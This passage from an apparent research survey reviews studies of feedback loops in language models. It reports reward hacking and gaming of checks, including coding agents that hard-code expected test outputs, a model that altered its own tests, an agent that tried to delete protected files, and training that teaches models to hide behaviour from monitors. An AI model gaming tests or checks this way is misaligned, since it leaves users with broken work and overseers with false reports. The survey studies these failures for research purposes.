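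| Rounds of training | Answers accepted (%) | Answers right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 30 |
| 1 | 92 | 79 |
| 5 | 93 | 72 |
| 10 | 94 | 60 |
| 20 | 97 | 34 |

The first round removes every mistake that the checker can catch, and accuracy jumps. In later rounds, the checker rejects a tenth of the right answers and none of the remaining wrong ones, so wrong answers become more common while the acceptance rate keeps rising. If the checker accepted every right answer, accuracy would stay at 81 percent. Repeated training lowers accuracy in this example only because some wrong answers pass more reliably than right ones.

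### Revising towards a score

Reward hacking can also happen while a model's weights stay fixed. *Feedback Loops with LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this happens. In *output refinement*, a model keeps rewriting a text to raise its score. For example, GPT-4 rewrote tweets to get more engagement from a simulated audience, and the tweets became more toxic. In *policy refinement*, a model changes its plan when it meets an obstacle. For example, a GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to complete its task. Both problems grew with more rounds of feedback, and the researchers concluded that neither better prompts nor larger models solved them.

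*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tweet experiment on four models and tested policy refinement on simulated tasks that required software tools.

| | Runs in which tweets became more toxic (%) | Tool tasks with unsafe behaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5 | 31.7 |
| GPT-4 | 76.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68.8 | 21.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.0 | 33.1 |

If toxicity changed at random, it would rise in about half of the runs, so the figure for GPT-3.5 is less striking than it looks. A statistical test still found an upward trend for all four models.

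Telling the model in the prompt to put safety first lowered the tweet figure from 69 to 35 percent for Qwen but only from 76 to 70 percent for GPT-4. Wan and colleagues' method lowered GPT-4's figure to 37 percent. It has the model list possible harms before it starts, then write several candidates and choose among them partly by a toxicity score. This makes the loop measure a side effect it had been ignoring, but it can't help with side effects that nobody thinks to list.

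Even the quality a loop is meant to improve can stop improving while its score rises. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 acted as both author and judge for 23 college application essays. The judge scored each draft and suggested changes, and the author rewrote each essay five times. Three human readers then scored every version using the same instructions as the judge. The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which levelled off and then fell in the last round. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving according to both the judge and the readers.

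When a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was also no longer statistically significant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. This suggests that the judge's standards drifted during the shared conversation, rather than that the essays had simply become good at fooling GPT-3.5. If so, using a fresh judge each round could prevent much of the inflation. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and human ratings of its later essays were rising.

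### Following a wrong test

In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when some feedback is wrong. They took 184 programming tasks and swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each. After every attempt, the model saw one test its program had failed, which could be correct or wrong. Separate hidden tests, all correct, measured whether the program worked.

When some of the tests were wrong, the share of programs Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote correctly fell from 68.9 percent to 51.2 percent over eight revisions. With correct tests, its accuracy rose over the rounds. GPT-5 began at 82.4 percent, fell to 71.4 percent after the first revision and rose to 79.7 percent after the second. Its accuracy kept alternating in smaller and smaller swings, and was 78.1 percent after the eighth. The feedback caused this alternation because no program could pass both a wrong test and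 the correct test it contradicted. GPT-5 tended to change its program to satisfy the wrong test, then undo the change when the correct one failed.

Few models mainly hard-coded the wrong outputs. More often, models reinterpreted the task and solved a different problem. This is reasonable if tests are usually more reliable than the model's reading of the task, but it carries errors in the tests into the final program.

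### Security over repeated revisions

A loop can also damage a property that it doesn't measure. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten C and Java programs in which security tools and expert reviewers had found no flaws. They asked GPT-4o to improve each program ten times in a row, using four kinds of request. The average number of flaws rose from 2.1 per program in the early rounds to 6.2 in the last three. Critical flaws increased by 37.6 percent after five rounds.

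Requests for new features produced the most flaws, 158, while requests for speed produced the largest number of critical flaws, 37. In one case, GPT-4o made a memory function faster by removing the check that kept it within its allotted memory. Even requests to improve security produced 38 flaws. About a quarter of those security revisions made the code safer overall, mostly in the first three rounds, but later revisions often introduced subtler mistakes that offset the gains.

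The design makes some decline likely, because the programs started with no known flaws and could only stay that way or get worse, and larger programs offer more places for mistakes. No human programmers made the same changes for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much of the decline is specific to GPT-4o. GPT-4o did not receive the results of the security checks, so it was not learning to get flaws past them.

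### Coding agents and visible tests

Coding agents often run the same tests many times while they write a program. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures what those tests miss, using two sets of tests for each of 30 large programming tasks. The visible tests check features separately, and the hidden tests combine them. Agents using models such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly all the visible tests but far fewer of the hidden ones. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points.

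In one run, a loop replaced a partly working program with a useless one. The task was to write a compiler, which translates code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex agent first wrote a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Later, it wrote a 2,900-line table of the expected outputs of the visible tests. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because it selected programs by their score on the visible tests.

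Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the features did not work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, partly because it could not group records after joining two tables. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results reward hacking, but much of it comes from incomplete work that an honest programmer could also produce after seeing only the visible tests.

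More search did not reliably close the gap. Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the gap from 35 to 9 percentage points on the database task, but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, the share of cases in which the visible score improved without any real improvement rose from 26.4 percent after 10 steps to 57.8 percent after 100. Having the agent criticise its own work reduced that share by 17 to 19 points in some tests, but increased it in others.

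Other experiments deliberately offer shortcuts, so their rates measure how agents respond to temptation and are weak evidence of how often they cheat in ordinary work. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents completed machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. The share of runs with reward hacking ranged from 20.8 to 76.1 percent across seven agents and averaged 57.1 percent. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 on hard programming tasks, and found in November that nearly every model tried at some point to find an existing answer instead of working one out.

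Reading an agent's code can reveal cheating that doesn't show in its test score. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language-model judge identified clear cases very well, and that hidden tests added little. Subtler cases are harder to detect. Zhao and colleagues cite another benchmark, TRACE, on which GPT-5.2 detected only 63 percent of the exploits.

### Training on the verdicts

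When a model is trained on a checker's verdicts, it can learn to take shortcuts routinely. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which the grader did not detect when a model altered the tests for its own code. By the end of training, the model cheated about 80 percent of the time, while a baseline model almost never tried to.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two closely related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks. Zhao and colleagues give its result as a rise in exploits from 0.6 to 13.9 percent with reinforcement learning. Because the models are closely related, this is better evidence that the training matters than a comparison of unrelated models would be.

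Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make Qwen3 8B better at revising programs in response to failed tests. When the tests were correct, eight revisions raised the trained model's accuracy by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 5.4 for a fine-tuned version without this training. When some tests were wrong, the trained model broke a program to satisfy a wrong test in 855 cases, compared with 229 for the original model. This suggests that the training made the model respond more strongly to both useful feedback and errors in the tests.

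But the model could be trained to respond less to wrong tests and still benefit from correct ones. When Chen and colleagues added examples with wrong tests to the training, the number of these cases fell to 85. With correct tests, eight revisions still added 10.6 points. Unlike the thermostat, the model has a description of the task and can compare each test with it. On a separate set of problems, the extra examples slightly lowered the model's final accuracy, from 38.0 to 37.4 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that it had become too reluctant to accept feedback on unfamiliar or difficult tasks.

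Human approval is an imperfect checker too. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to write replies that users would mark with a heart. Users had often given hearts to friendly farewells, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent under the strongest training. The flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025 was a related but more serious failure. Training a model against a monitor that penalises bad behaviour can also teach it to hide the behaviour rather than stop it.

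### A cheap model with an expensive checker

Many companies reduce costs with a *cascade*, in which a cheap model answers first and a second model checks the answer. If the checker rejects it, a more expensive model supplies a replacement. The company can then train the cheap model, called the student, on the replacements so that it needs the expensive model less often. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) tested this arrangement on mathematics problems with known answers, which the checker did not see.

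On GSM8K, GPT-4o mini accepted 12 percent of the wrong answers from a student with 0.5 billion parameters and 55 percent of those from a student with 14 billion. The rate levelled off among the three largest students, and the differences between them could be due to chance. This matches Iyengar's finding that unit tests catch a smaller share of a stronger model's mistakes, though a stronger model also makes fewer mistakes.

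A stronger checker caught far more errors. On harder problems, a 7-billion-parameter student was wrong 39 percent of the time. As the checker, GPT-4o mini accepted 42 percent of those wrong answers, so users would see about 16 wrong answers per 100 questions. GPT-4.1 accepted 5 percent, or about 2 per 100 questions, but it sent 46 percent of all questions to the expensive model.

Rajput and colleagues conclude that using a good checker cancels the savings, but most of the expense comes from the weak student. The student got 78 of 200 problems wrong. GPT-4.1, the checker, rejected 92 answers, of which about 74 were wrong and about 18 were right. A perfect checker would still have sent 78 problems to the expensive model.

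They then trained the 7-billion-parameter student on replacements for its rejected GSM8K answers, with GPT-4o mini as the checker. The company's *dashboard*, which is the checker's estimate of the error rate, stayed at about 3 percent throughout. The true share of wrong answers reaching users ranged from 14 to 32 percent. It stayed near 13 percent in a comparison run without training, so the training caused the increase in this run.

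The result comes from a single training run, and another random seed could give a different path, but ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The gap is also easy to detect by checking a random sample of answers against known solutions. In a sample of 100, a company would expect about 14 errors at the lowest true error rate, instead of the 3 expected from the dashboard's figure.

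The student got worse without learning to deceive the checker. Its training used only the replacements, so it never received a reward for a wrong answer that passed. Every student that Rajput and colleagues trained this way got worse, whichever of three models supplied the replacements. With continued training, students stopped following the required answer format and eventually got everything wrong. The experiment therefore shows that a checker can hide damage from a bad training method, but it can't show what would happen in a loop that worked.

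### The conservation conjecture

Rajput and colleagues propose that when a loop does improve the student, the errors the checker misses will remain. Suppose the student gets 30 percent of questions wrong and the checker accepts 40 percent of those errors. The checker then misses errors in 12 percent of all answers and catches them in 18 percent. Only the caught errors lead to corrections, so training can eliminate the 18 percent while the 12 percent remain.

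The dashboard then improves dramatically, but users may notice no difference. If the expensive model is always right, it was already replacing the 18 percent before users saw them, so users get wrong answers to 12 percent of questions both before and after training. The company has saved money, but its answers are no more reliable. This argument concerns errors that a loop can't remove. It does not imply that the loop must add errors or turn caught errors into undetected ones.

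Even that limit depends on an assumption. A student that learns from corrected mistakes may also stop making similar mistakes that the checker had missed. If each percentage point of caught errors removed also removes s points of undetected ones, the final rate of undetected errors is

b_final = b₀ − s·d₀,

where b₀ is the initial rate of undetected errors and d₀ the initial rate of caught ones. The final rate can't fall below zero. With s = 0, all 12 percent remain. With s = 0.5, 3 percent remain, and with s at two-thirds or more, none do.

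No language model in the experiments improved, so the conjecture is untested on real models. Rajput and colleagues instead simulated a small statistical model that sorted inputs into ten categories, with a checker that accepted every answer in one chosen region. Over 20 random seeds, training lowered the rate of undetected errors from 33.4 to 24.9 percent, whereas the conjecture without spillover predicts no fall. This corresponds to an s of about 0.83, which would remove every undetected error in the 30 percent example. Nobody has measured s for language models, and it could be very different.

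Training on accepted answers as well as replacements could make undetected errors more common, because the student would learn some wrong answers as correct. In the simulation, this left 29.6 percent of answers wrong and undetected, which was worse than training on replacements alone but better than no training.

Better information about which answers were wrong helped more. Rejecting any answer that failed at least one of four checkers with independent blind spots lowered the final error rate from 25 to 14 percent. Checking a random 40 percent of answers against the truth and training on the errors lowered it only to 22 percent, because many of those checks were in areas where the ordinary checker already worked. With a perfect checker, no errors reached users.

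## Experiments on activation steering and its side effects

The loops described so far feed text back to a model or retrain its weights. Activation steering is the closest thing to classical control in a language model, because the correction is a list of numbers whose size an engineer can set exactly. Some researchers have applied controllers from engineering to steering, and others have measured how steering affects behaviours it was not meant to change.

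### Building and adding a steering vector

Suppose a layer's activations consisted of only two numbers, which average (4, 1) over a set of rude replies and (1, 3) over a set of polite ones. The steering vector towards politeness is the difference between these averages, r = (−3, 2). With α = 0.5, the rule x + αr moves an activation of (5, 2) to (3.5, 3), which is closer to the polite average. The same rule moves an activation that starts at the polite average past it, to (−0.5, 4), because nothing measures how polite the reply already is.

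A common alternative, *directional ablation*, removes an activation's component along r. If r has length 1, the rule replaces the activation x with x − r(r·x), where r·x is the amount of the behaviour in x. The change therefore depends on a measurement of the activation, but not of the output text.

### PID Steering

Nguyen and colleagues treat a model's layers as the time steps of a control system. Let e(k) be the gap at layer k between the average activation on prompts that show the desired behaviour and the average on prompts that don't. Let u(k) be the push at that layer. They approximate the gap at the next layer as

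e(k+1) = A·e(k) − A·u(k) + w,

where A describes how the layer transforms small changes, and w is a disturbance that arises because the layer treats different prompts differently. In a real model, e, u and w are long lists of numbers and A is a matrix, but single numbers are enough to show what each part of the controller does.

A proportional controller sets u(k) = K_p·e(k). If w stays constant, the gap settles at w/(1 − A(1 − K_p)). With A = 1, K_p = 0.5 and w = 0.1, a gap that starts at 1 shrinks to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 over the next three layers. It then approaches 0.2, a leftover error like the thermostat's.

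PID Steering adds two terms to the push:

u(k) = K_p·r(k) + K_i·(r(0) + … + r(k−1)) + K_d·(r(k) − r(k−1)),

where r(k) is the measured gap at layer k. The integral term, with gain K_i, keeps growing as long as any gap remains, so the gap can settle only at zero. In the example, K_i = 0.2 removes the leftover error, but the accumulated push first carries the gap past zero to about −0.4 at the fifth layer. It stays within 0.05 of zero only from the fifteenth layer on. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has 26 layers, so an overshoot like this would last for much of the network. The derivative term, with gain K_d, weakens the push while the gap is shrinking quickly, which is meant to reduce the overshoot.

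Nguyen and colleagues observed this pattern in a randomly initialised 150-layer network and in Qwen2.5 3B. Proportional steering left a gap, adding the integral term removed it after a large overshoot, and adding the derivative term greatly reduced the overshoot. They also prove that the integral term can cancel only the part of the disturbance that steering can reach through the layers, so some error may remain.

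The paper calls this a closed-loop design, but the feedback runs only while the researchers compute the vectors. They pass training prompts through one layer, measure the average gap, apply a push, and pass the steered activations to the next layer, where they measure again. This is real feedback across layers, because early pushes affect later ones. It produces one fixed vector per layer, which the model then adds for every user's prompt. These vectors may suit the average prompt, but they don't adjust to any particular one. Even when the average gap is zero, individual prompts can have errors if half of them overshoot the target and the other half fall short.

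Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 prompts that tend to make models write toxic text. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text, in this case Wikipedia sentences, so higher is worse. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. PID Steering extends the proportional method in the table.

| | Toxic text (%) | Perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, unsteered | 4.17 | 13.98 | 53.1 |
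| with proportional steering | 0.68 | 14.92 | 51.8 |
| with PID Steering | 0.51 | 15.22 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, unsteered | 5.80 | 9.06 | 65.3 |
| with proportional steering | 1.21 | 9.83 | 64.2 |
| with PID Steering | 0.72 | 9.56 | 64.5 |

PID Steering produced the lowest toxicity in both models, although it beat proportional steering by about as much as results varied between runs. Its side effects were slightly larger on Gemma and slightly smaller on Llama.

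### Measuring while the model writes

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, point out that because PID Steering computes its signals in advance, it is "effectively yielding an open-loop solution". Their own method, A-LQR, takes a new measurement at every layer for every word the model writes. Let v be the steering vector scaled to length 1, and z the current activation. The amount of the behaviour present is v·z, and the push is

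u = (β − v·z)·Kv,

where β is the target amount and K is a matrix of gains. If the target is 10 and the measured amount is 4, the push is six times Kv. At 9 it is only one times Kv, and at 12 the controller pushes in the opposite direction.

The gains come from the *linear-quadratic regulator*, a method that Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It finds the gains that minimize the total of the squared distance from the target at every layer and a penalty for the squared size of every push. This requires predicting how a push at one layer will affect later ones, so Skifstad and colleagues replace each layer with a linear approximation around a typical activation. They calculate the gains once and reuse them for every prompt.

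Reusing the gains is safe only if a layer behaves much the same way on different prompts. In Gemma 2 2B's early and late layers, the linear approximations for different prompts had a similarity of up to about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the middle layers, the similarity was about 0.5 even for prompts on the same subject. The approximation is therefore rough in those layers, and the controller has to correct some of its own prediction errors.

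The next table shows results for four models. The truthfulness score comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by refusing to answer. Skifstad and colleagues did not use MMLU to tune the controller, so it can serve as an independent second measure when testing for redistribution.

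| | Toxic text (%) | Truthfulness score | MMLU while steering for truthfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.16 → 0.18 | 48.6 → 67.8 | 51.9 → 48.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.14 → 0.12 | 46.2 → 63.6 | 64.7 → 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.26 → 0.12 | 53.2 → 76.3 | 78.8 → 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 3.72 → 0.22 | 55.3 → 84.7 | 82.8 → 75.4 |

A-LQR cut toxicity by a factor of 17 to 43 in these models, and steering against toxicity changed their MMLU scores by only about one percentage point. Steering for truthfulness lowered the MMLU scores of both Qwen models by about seven points but did not lower Llama's. The Qwen results are a clear example of trading one kind of failure for another, because the two runs differed only in the controller. With it, the models avoided popular misconceptions more often but got more ordinary questions wrong.

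### How side effects grow with strength

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) presents SteerScope, the broadest comparison of steering methods so far. It covers 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Each method had to make the model bring one of 500 concepts into its answers to ordinary requests, and GPT-4o mini scored how clearly the concept appeared on a scale from 0 to 2. Eleven other measures covered fluency, relevance to the request, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and safety. The composite side effect is the average loss on these eleven measures, with each loss taken as a share of the measure's full range.

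For most methods with an adjustable strength, the intended effect and the side effects increased together. One of the strongest methods, A-PSR, adjusts its push to the activation at each word. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, but scores on the other measures fell by an average of 11 and 12 percent of the range, respectively. Methods that build a vector directly from average activations generally had a worse trade-off than those that learn the push by training.

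None of the activation methods had a stronger intended effect than a written instruction without also having larger composite side effects. Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights to check whether this result depended on weighting all eleven measures equally. When the weights were drawn evenly from all possible combinations, the result held in more than 99 percent of cases for both models. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, it held in 89 percent of cases for the smaller model and 92 percent for the larger one.

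Part of this loss in quality comes from the task itself. An answer about tax returns that has to mention volcanoes will be less relevant than one that doesn't, whatever method is used to add them. But this can't explain the differences between methods with similar effects. In a separate test on Gemma 2 2B, the written instruction raised the concept score by 0.96 points and lowered fluency by only 0.01. HyperSteer, which uses a second network to generate a steering vector from a description of the concept, raised the concept score by 0.79 points and lowered fluency by 0.16.

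Side effects also depend on the prompts. The same test used requests in English, then in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The figures are changes in points on 0-to-2 scales, and the simplest method is the difference of averages described above.

| | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages | Fluency loss, English | Fluency loss, other languages |
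|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

For the difference of averages, the intended effect stayed the same in the other languages while the losses more than doubled. A developer who checked only the intended effect would have missed the larger losses. Measuring side effects on one set of prompts does not establish that steering is safe on another.

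### Which behaviours move together

Steering disturbs some behaviours much more than others. Siu and colleagues steered three models with five methods and measured the effects on nine areas of behaviour, using 18 datasets. Steering substantially changed moral and political judgements, as well as social behaviours such as flattering the user, promoting particular brands, claiming human traits and trying to prolong a conversation. For both groups, the typical change was more than 10 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B and about 5 points on the other two models. Reasoning ability changed by less than 2 points in every case. These figures count improvements as well as losses, so they measure how much steering disturbs a behaviour rather than how much harm it does.

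Steering that successfully reduced hallucination usually had small side effects. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with PCA, which uses the main direction of variation in the activations instead of the difference between averages, the model invented fewer facts and some of its social behaviours improved. Steering with CAA also reduced invented facts, but it made the model more likely to contradict the text it had been given, while PCA made this less likely. The side effects therefore depended on the steering vector as well as the goal.

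There were exceptions. Steering against answers that contradict the given text caused large swings in social bias and political views in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the political shifts went in opposite directions. Steering against bias had only small effects on bias but still changed how often some models hallucinated. In Qwen2.5 7B, reducing the model's use of stereotypes when answering ambiguous questions could make it more likely to agree with openly prejudiced statements.

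Siu and colleagues tried two ways to limit the side effects of steering. The first was a filter that rejects steering settings if they change the model's next-word predictions too much on ordinary prompts. Removing the filter made steering against hallucination more effective, but often more than doubled its side effects. The second was *conditional steering*, which compares the activations on each prompt with a reference pattern and steers only if they are similar enough. For hallucination, this was typically the most effective setting and added few side effects. It worked poorly for bias, because the prompts about bias looked so similar to ordinary ones that the steering switched on too often. Conditional steering takes its measurement before it acts and never checks the result, so its success on hallucination shows that measurement can help, but not that feedback does.

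### Predicting side effects

If developers could predict side effects, they would know what to test before deploying a steering vector. A common shortcut is to assume that steering one behaviour will affect another if their vectors point in similar directions. Ong and colleagues tested this shortcut on their measurements of 67 behaviours. Vector similarity explained at most 19 percent of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refined versions explained 23 percent. Low similarity to the vector for refusing harmful requests also did not mean that steering would leave refusals unchanged.

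The similarity between two steering vectors can't predict side effects in general, because it gives the same prediction whichever behaviour is steered, and the side effects often differ. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26 percent had effects with opposite signs.

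Ong and colleagues' method instead follows the push through the network. Using only text from the unsteered model, they learn a map J that predicts how a change at the steered layer will appear a few layers later, and a probe w for each behaviour that estimates how strongly the later activations express it. The predicted effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is then roughly

w_j · (J r_i),

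where r_i is the steering vector for behaviour i. Swapping i and j gives w_i · (J r_j), which can have a different size or sign.

For the side effects that the method flagged as major, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78 percent of cases, clearly outperforming simpler methods. These predictions can help decide which behaviours to test first, although roughly a quarter of them are wrong. Predicting side effects also takes much less work than measuring them, which required about 128,000 generated texts for each model. The size of a side effect depended mainly on which behaviour was affected, so some behaviours are sensitive to almost any steering.

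Whether answers became longer or shorter accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in side effects in each model. Steering towards initiative, for example, also led to deeper explanations and less concise answers. Some of this pattern is true by definition, since an answer can't become both longer and shorter. But the same pattern explained only 9 to 10 percent of the variation in unsteered text, which suggests that steering links behaviours that usually vary more independently. About half of the significant side effects remained almost unchanged when Ong and colleagues removed this pattern from the data.

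### The waterbed comparison

Stronger steering produces more of the intended behaviour and more damage elsewhere, which looks like a waterbed effect. Bode's integral can't explain this, because behaviours aren't frequencies and most of the steering vectors in these experiments are fixed and applied without feedback.

A more direct explanation is that the model's internal representations overlap. Suppose a later part of the network estimates flattery by taking the dot product of the activation with a direction w. Adding 10 times a steering vector r of length 1 changes that estimate by 10 times w·r. The estimate rises by 3 if w·r is 0.3, falls by 2 if it is −0.2, and stays the same if it is 0. Doubling the steering strength doubles both the intended effect and the side effect, at least while the network responds roughly linearly. Very strong steering probably does extra damage by moving the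 activations outside the range that occurred in training, where the model's output can become repetitive or incoherent.

Under this explanation, side effects can be good or bad, and they don't have to add up to a fixed total. In SteerScope, for example, some weak pushes raised Gemma 2 2B's MMLU score. Reversing the same vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss, so the gain depended on the direction of the push, not just its small size. Damage also varies widely between cases with the same target. Under A-LQR, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B gained 17 and 23 points in truthfulness, but only Qwen lost MMLU accuracy.

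Some overlap may still be unavoidable. Siu and colleagues suggest that models use *superposition*, in which a layer represents more concepts than there are numbers in its activations. A layer with a thousand numbers has room for only a thousand directions that are all at right angles to one another, so if it represents more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap. A push along one would then usually disturb others, although each disturbance could be very small. Siu and colleagues did not test this hypothesis. Even if it is correct, it doesn't imply that the disturbances add up to a fixed amount or that they affect behaviours anyone cares about.

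### Whether feedback reduces side effects

Feedback could reduce side effects by avoiding unnecessary pushes. Suppose one prompt needs a push of 1 to reach the target and another needs a push of 5. A fixed push has to be 5 to reach the target on both, for a total of 10, while a controller that adjusts the push for each prompt needs a total of only 6. If side effects are proportional to the push, feedback cuts them by 40 percent. But the whole reduction comes from the first prompt. The second still needs a push of 5, which has the same side effects with or without a controller if the vector is the same.

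The best evidence for this benefit comes from *diffusion language models*, which start with a blank text and fill it in over many passes, so a controller can read a tentative answer before it becomes final. *Noise Out, Bias In* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) studies steering during this process as a security risk, because someone with access to a deployed system could use it to make the model's answers more biased. On the paper's main task, 7.8 percent of answers were invalid with feedback, compared with 20.8 percent with a constant push of the same average strength along the same vector. When the constant was set separately for each question to match the controller's average push on that question, 13.4 percent were still invalid. The unsteered model gave no invalid answers, so feedback reduced the damage from steering but did not eliminate it.

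The result did not hold on another diffusion model, where a well-chosen constant push shifted the answers slightly more than feedback did and neither method produced invalid answers. Hashmi and colleagues conclude that feedback helps when different questions need very different pushes, and adds little when one strength suits them all. They also ran the controller in reverse to suppress bias, which left only 1.8 percent of answers invalid. But the model already showed almost no bias on those questions, so the test can't show whether the controller would correct serious bias.

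Skifstad and colleagues also built S-PID, a PID controller that measures the activations as the model writes, and their results for ordinary language models are mixed. On Gemma 2 2B, S-PID reduced toxicity to 0.80 percent but raised the perplexity of the model's own text from about 9 to 11.7. A fixed method called Mean-AcT reduced toxicity further, to 0.50 percent, left perplexity almost unchanged and kept a slightly higher MMLU score. On Qwen2.5 14B, S-PID did better. It cut toxicity to 0.60 percent with no rise in perplexity, while Mean-AcT failed to reduce toxicity and worsened perplexity. The methods differ in more than feedback, so neither result isolates its effect.

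The side effects also depend on the controller. When Skifstad and colleagues used especially toxic prompts and increased the target step by step, S-PID's output became repetitive or incoherent at high settings on most models, while A-LQR's held up better. But the two controllers can reduce toxicity by different amounts at the same setting. At similar levels of toxicity, A-LQR's text was generally more varied on the Qwen models, while S-PID's was generally more varied on both Gemma models. On the Llama models, S-PID's text was more varied after moderate reductions in toxicity, and A-LQR's was generally more varied after the largest reductions. More varied text isn't always better, since random words also score highly for variety.

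The evidence shows that measuring during generation often helps steering reach its target. The evidence that it reduces side effects is limited to particular cases, mostly involving broken or repetitive text. SteeringSafety and SteerScope, which measure a wide range of behaviours, did not test PID Steering or A-LQR. A-PSR, the method in SteerScope that adjusts its push to each activation, still had large side effects.

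A fair test would compare a fixed push with a controller that measures the activations at every word, using the same model and steering vector for both. Researchers would tune both methods until they reduced toxicity by the same amount, then measure the behaviours that Siu and colleagues found most sensitive. If pushing harder than necessary causes most of the damage, the controller should cause less damage than the fixed push on prompts that need little steering, and about the same on prompts that need a lot.

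## What records of deployed systems show

Records of deployed systems cover real tasks and long runs, and include failures that nobody planned. But operators rarely repeat the same work with the loop switched off, and they seldom know the right answer to a user's question. So a record can show that a loop failed, and often how, but usually not how many errors it prevented. Companies and developers also write mostly about failures, so their reports are poor evidence of how common they are.

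### Checks that always passed

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that had run on one Mac since March 2026. It answers its owner over WhatsApp and Discord and runs about 40 scheduled jobs, many of which use language models. It has more than 4,000 unit tests and 827 automated checks. In control terms, the checks are the sensor. Wu and Claude, which helps develop the system, are the controller because they make the repairs. Over eight weeks, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which something had failed while every automated indicator looked healthy. The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days.

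In one incident, the program that ran the checks looked for each check's code under one field name, but 67 checks stored it under another. For months, the program ran an empty piece of code for each of these checks and recorded a pass. A sensor like this reports no error whatever happens, so the loop never acts. The dashboard in the cascade experiment was similarly reassuring, although it did measure something. Wu found the fault after deliberately breaking what a new check was supposed to protect and seeing the check still pass. Such a test needs no record of right answers, because the person who plants the fault knows that the check should fail.

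Other readings were lost before they reached the controller. A summary function counted checks that returned a failure but ignored checks that crashed, so the audit reported that every rule held. In another case, a daily digest failed two days in a row because a language-model service had used up its free quota. The service's response included this explanation, but three programs in turn passed on less and less of it, leaving the loop with a generic server error and without the information needed to correct the problem.

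In the strangest failures, a language model turned error messages into invented content. One nightly job used a model to look for themes in about 290 notes. A malformed character cut a request short, and the server returned an error. The job logged diagnostics to the same output stream as its results, so the error messages ended up among the findings. A later prompt passed them to the model, which wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a company that hosts AI models. The owner received this analysis as a routine digest. The most important repair was to send the diagnostics to a separate stream.

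In the longest incident, macOS blocked backups to an external disk for 60 days. It also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate. These tools returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal, so the sensor gave the same result whether it found nothing or was blocked from checking.

The owner noticed about 70 percent of the hidden failures by reading the assistant's messages, which the automated checks did not do. Unit tests caught almost none, partly because a failure that a test caught would not have counted as hidden. The study covers a single system. Wu and Claude classified the incidents themselves, and Claude also drafted the paper.

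In these incidents, sensors failed, which left errors in place. None of them shows a feedback loop suppressing old failures and creating new ones. The invented crisis comes closest, since a visible error became a plausible falsehood, but it was caused by a logging mistake rather than an attempt at correction.

### Repairs that caused new failures

Some of the repairs to Wu's system added errors. One repair, a helper program that retried failed commands, passed its failure code on to the scripts that called it. Twenty of those scripts were set to stop at any error, so they stopped halfway without reporting anything. Wu calls the result worse than the original fault.

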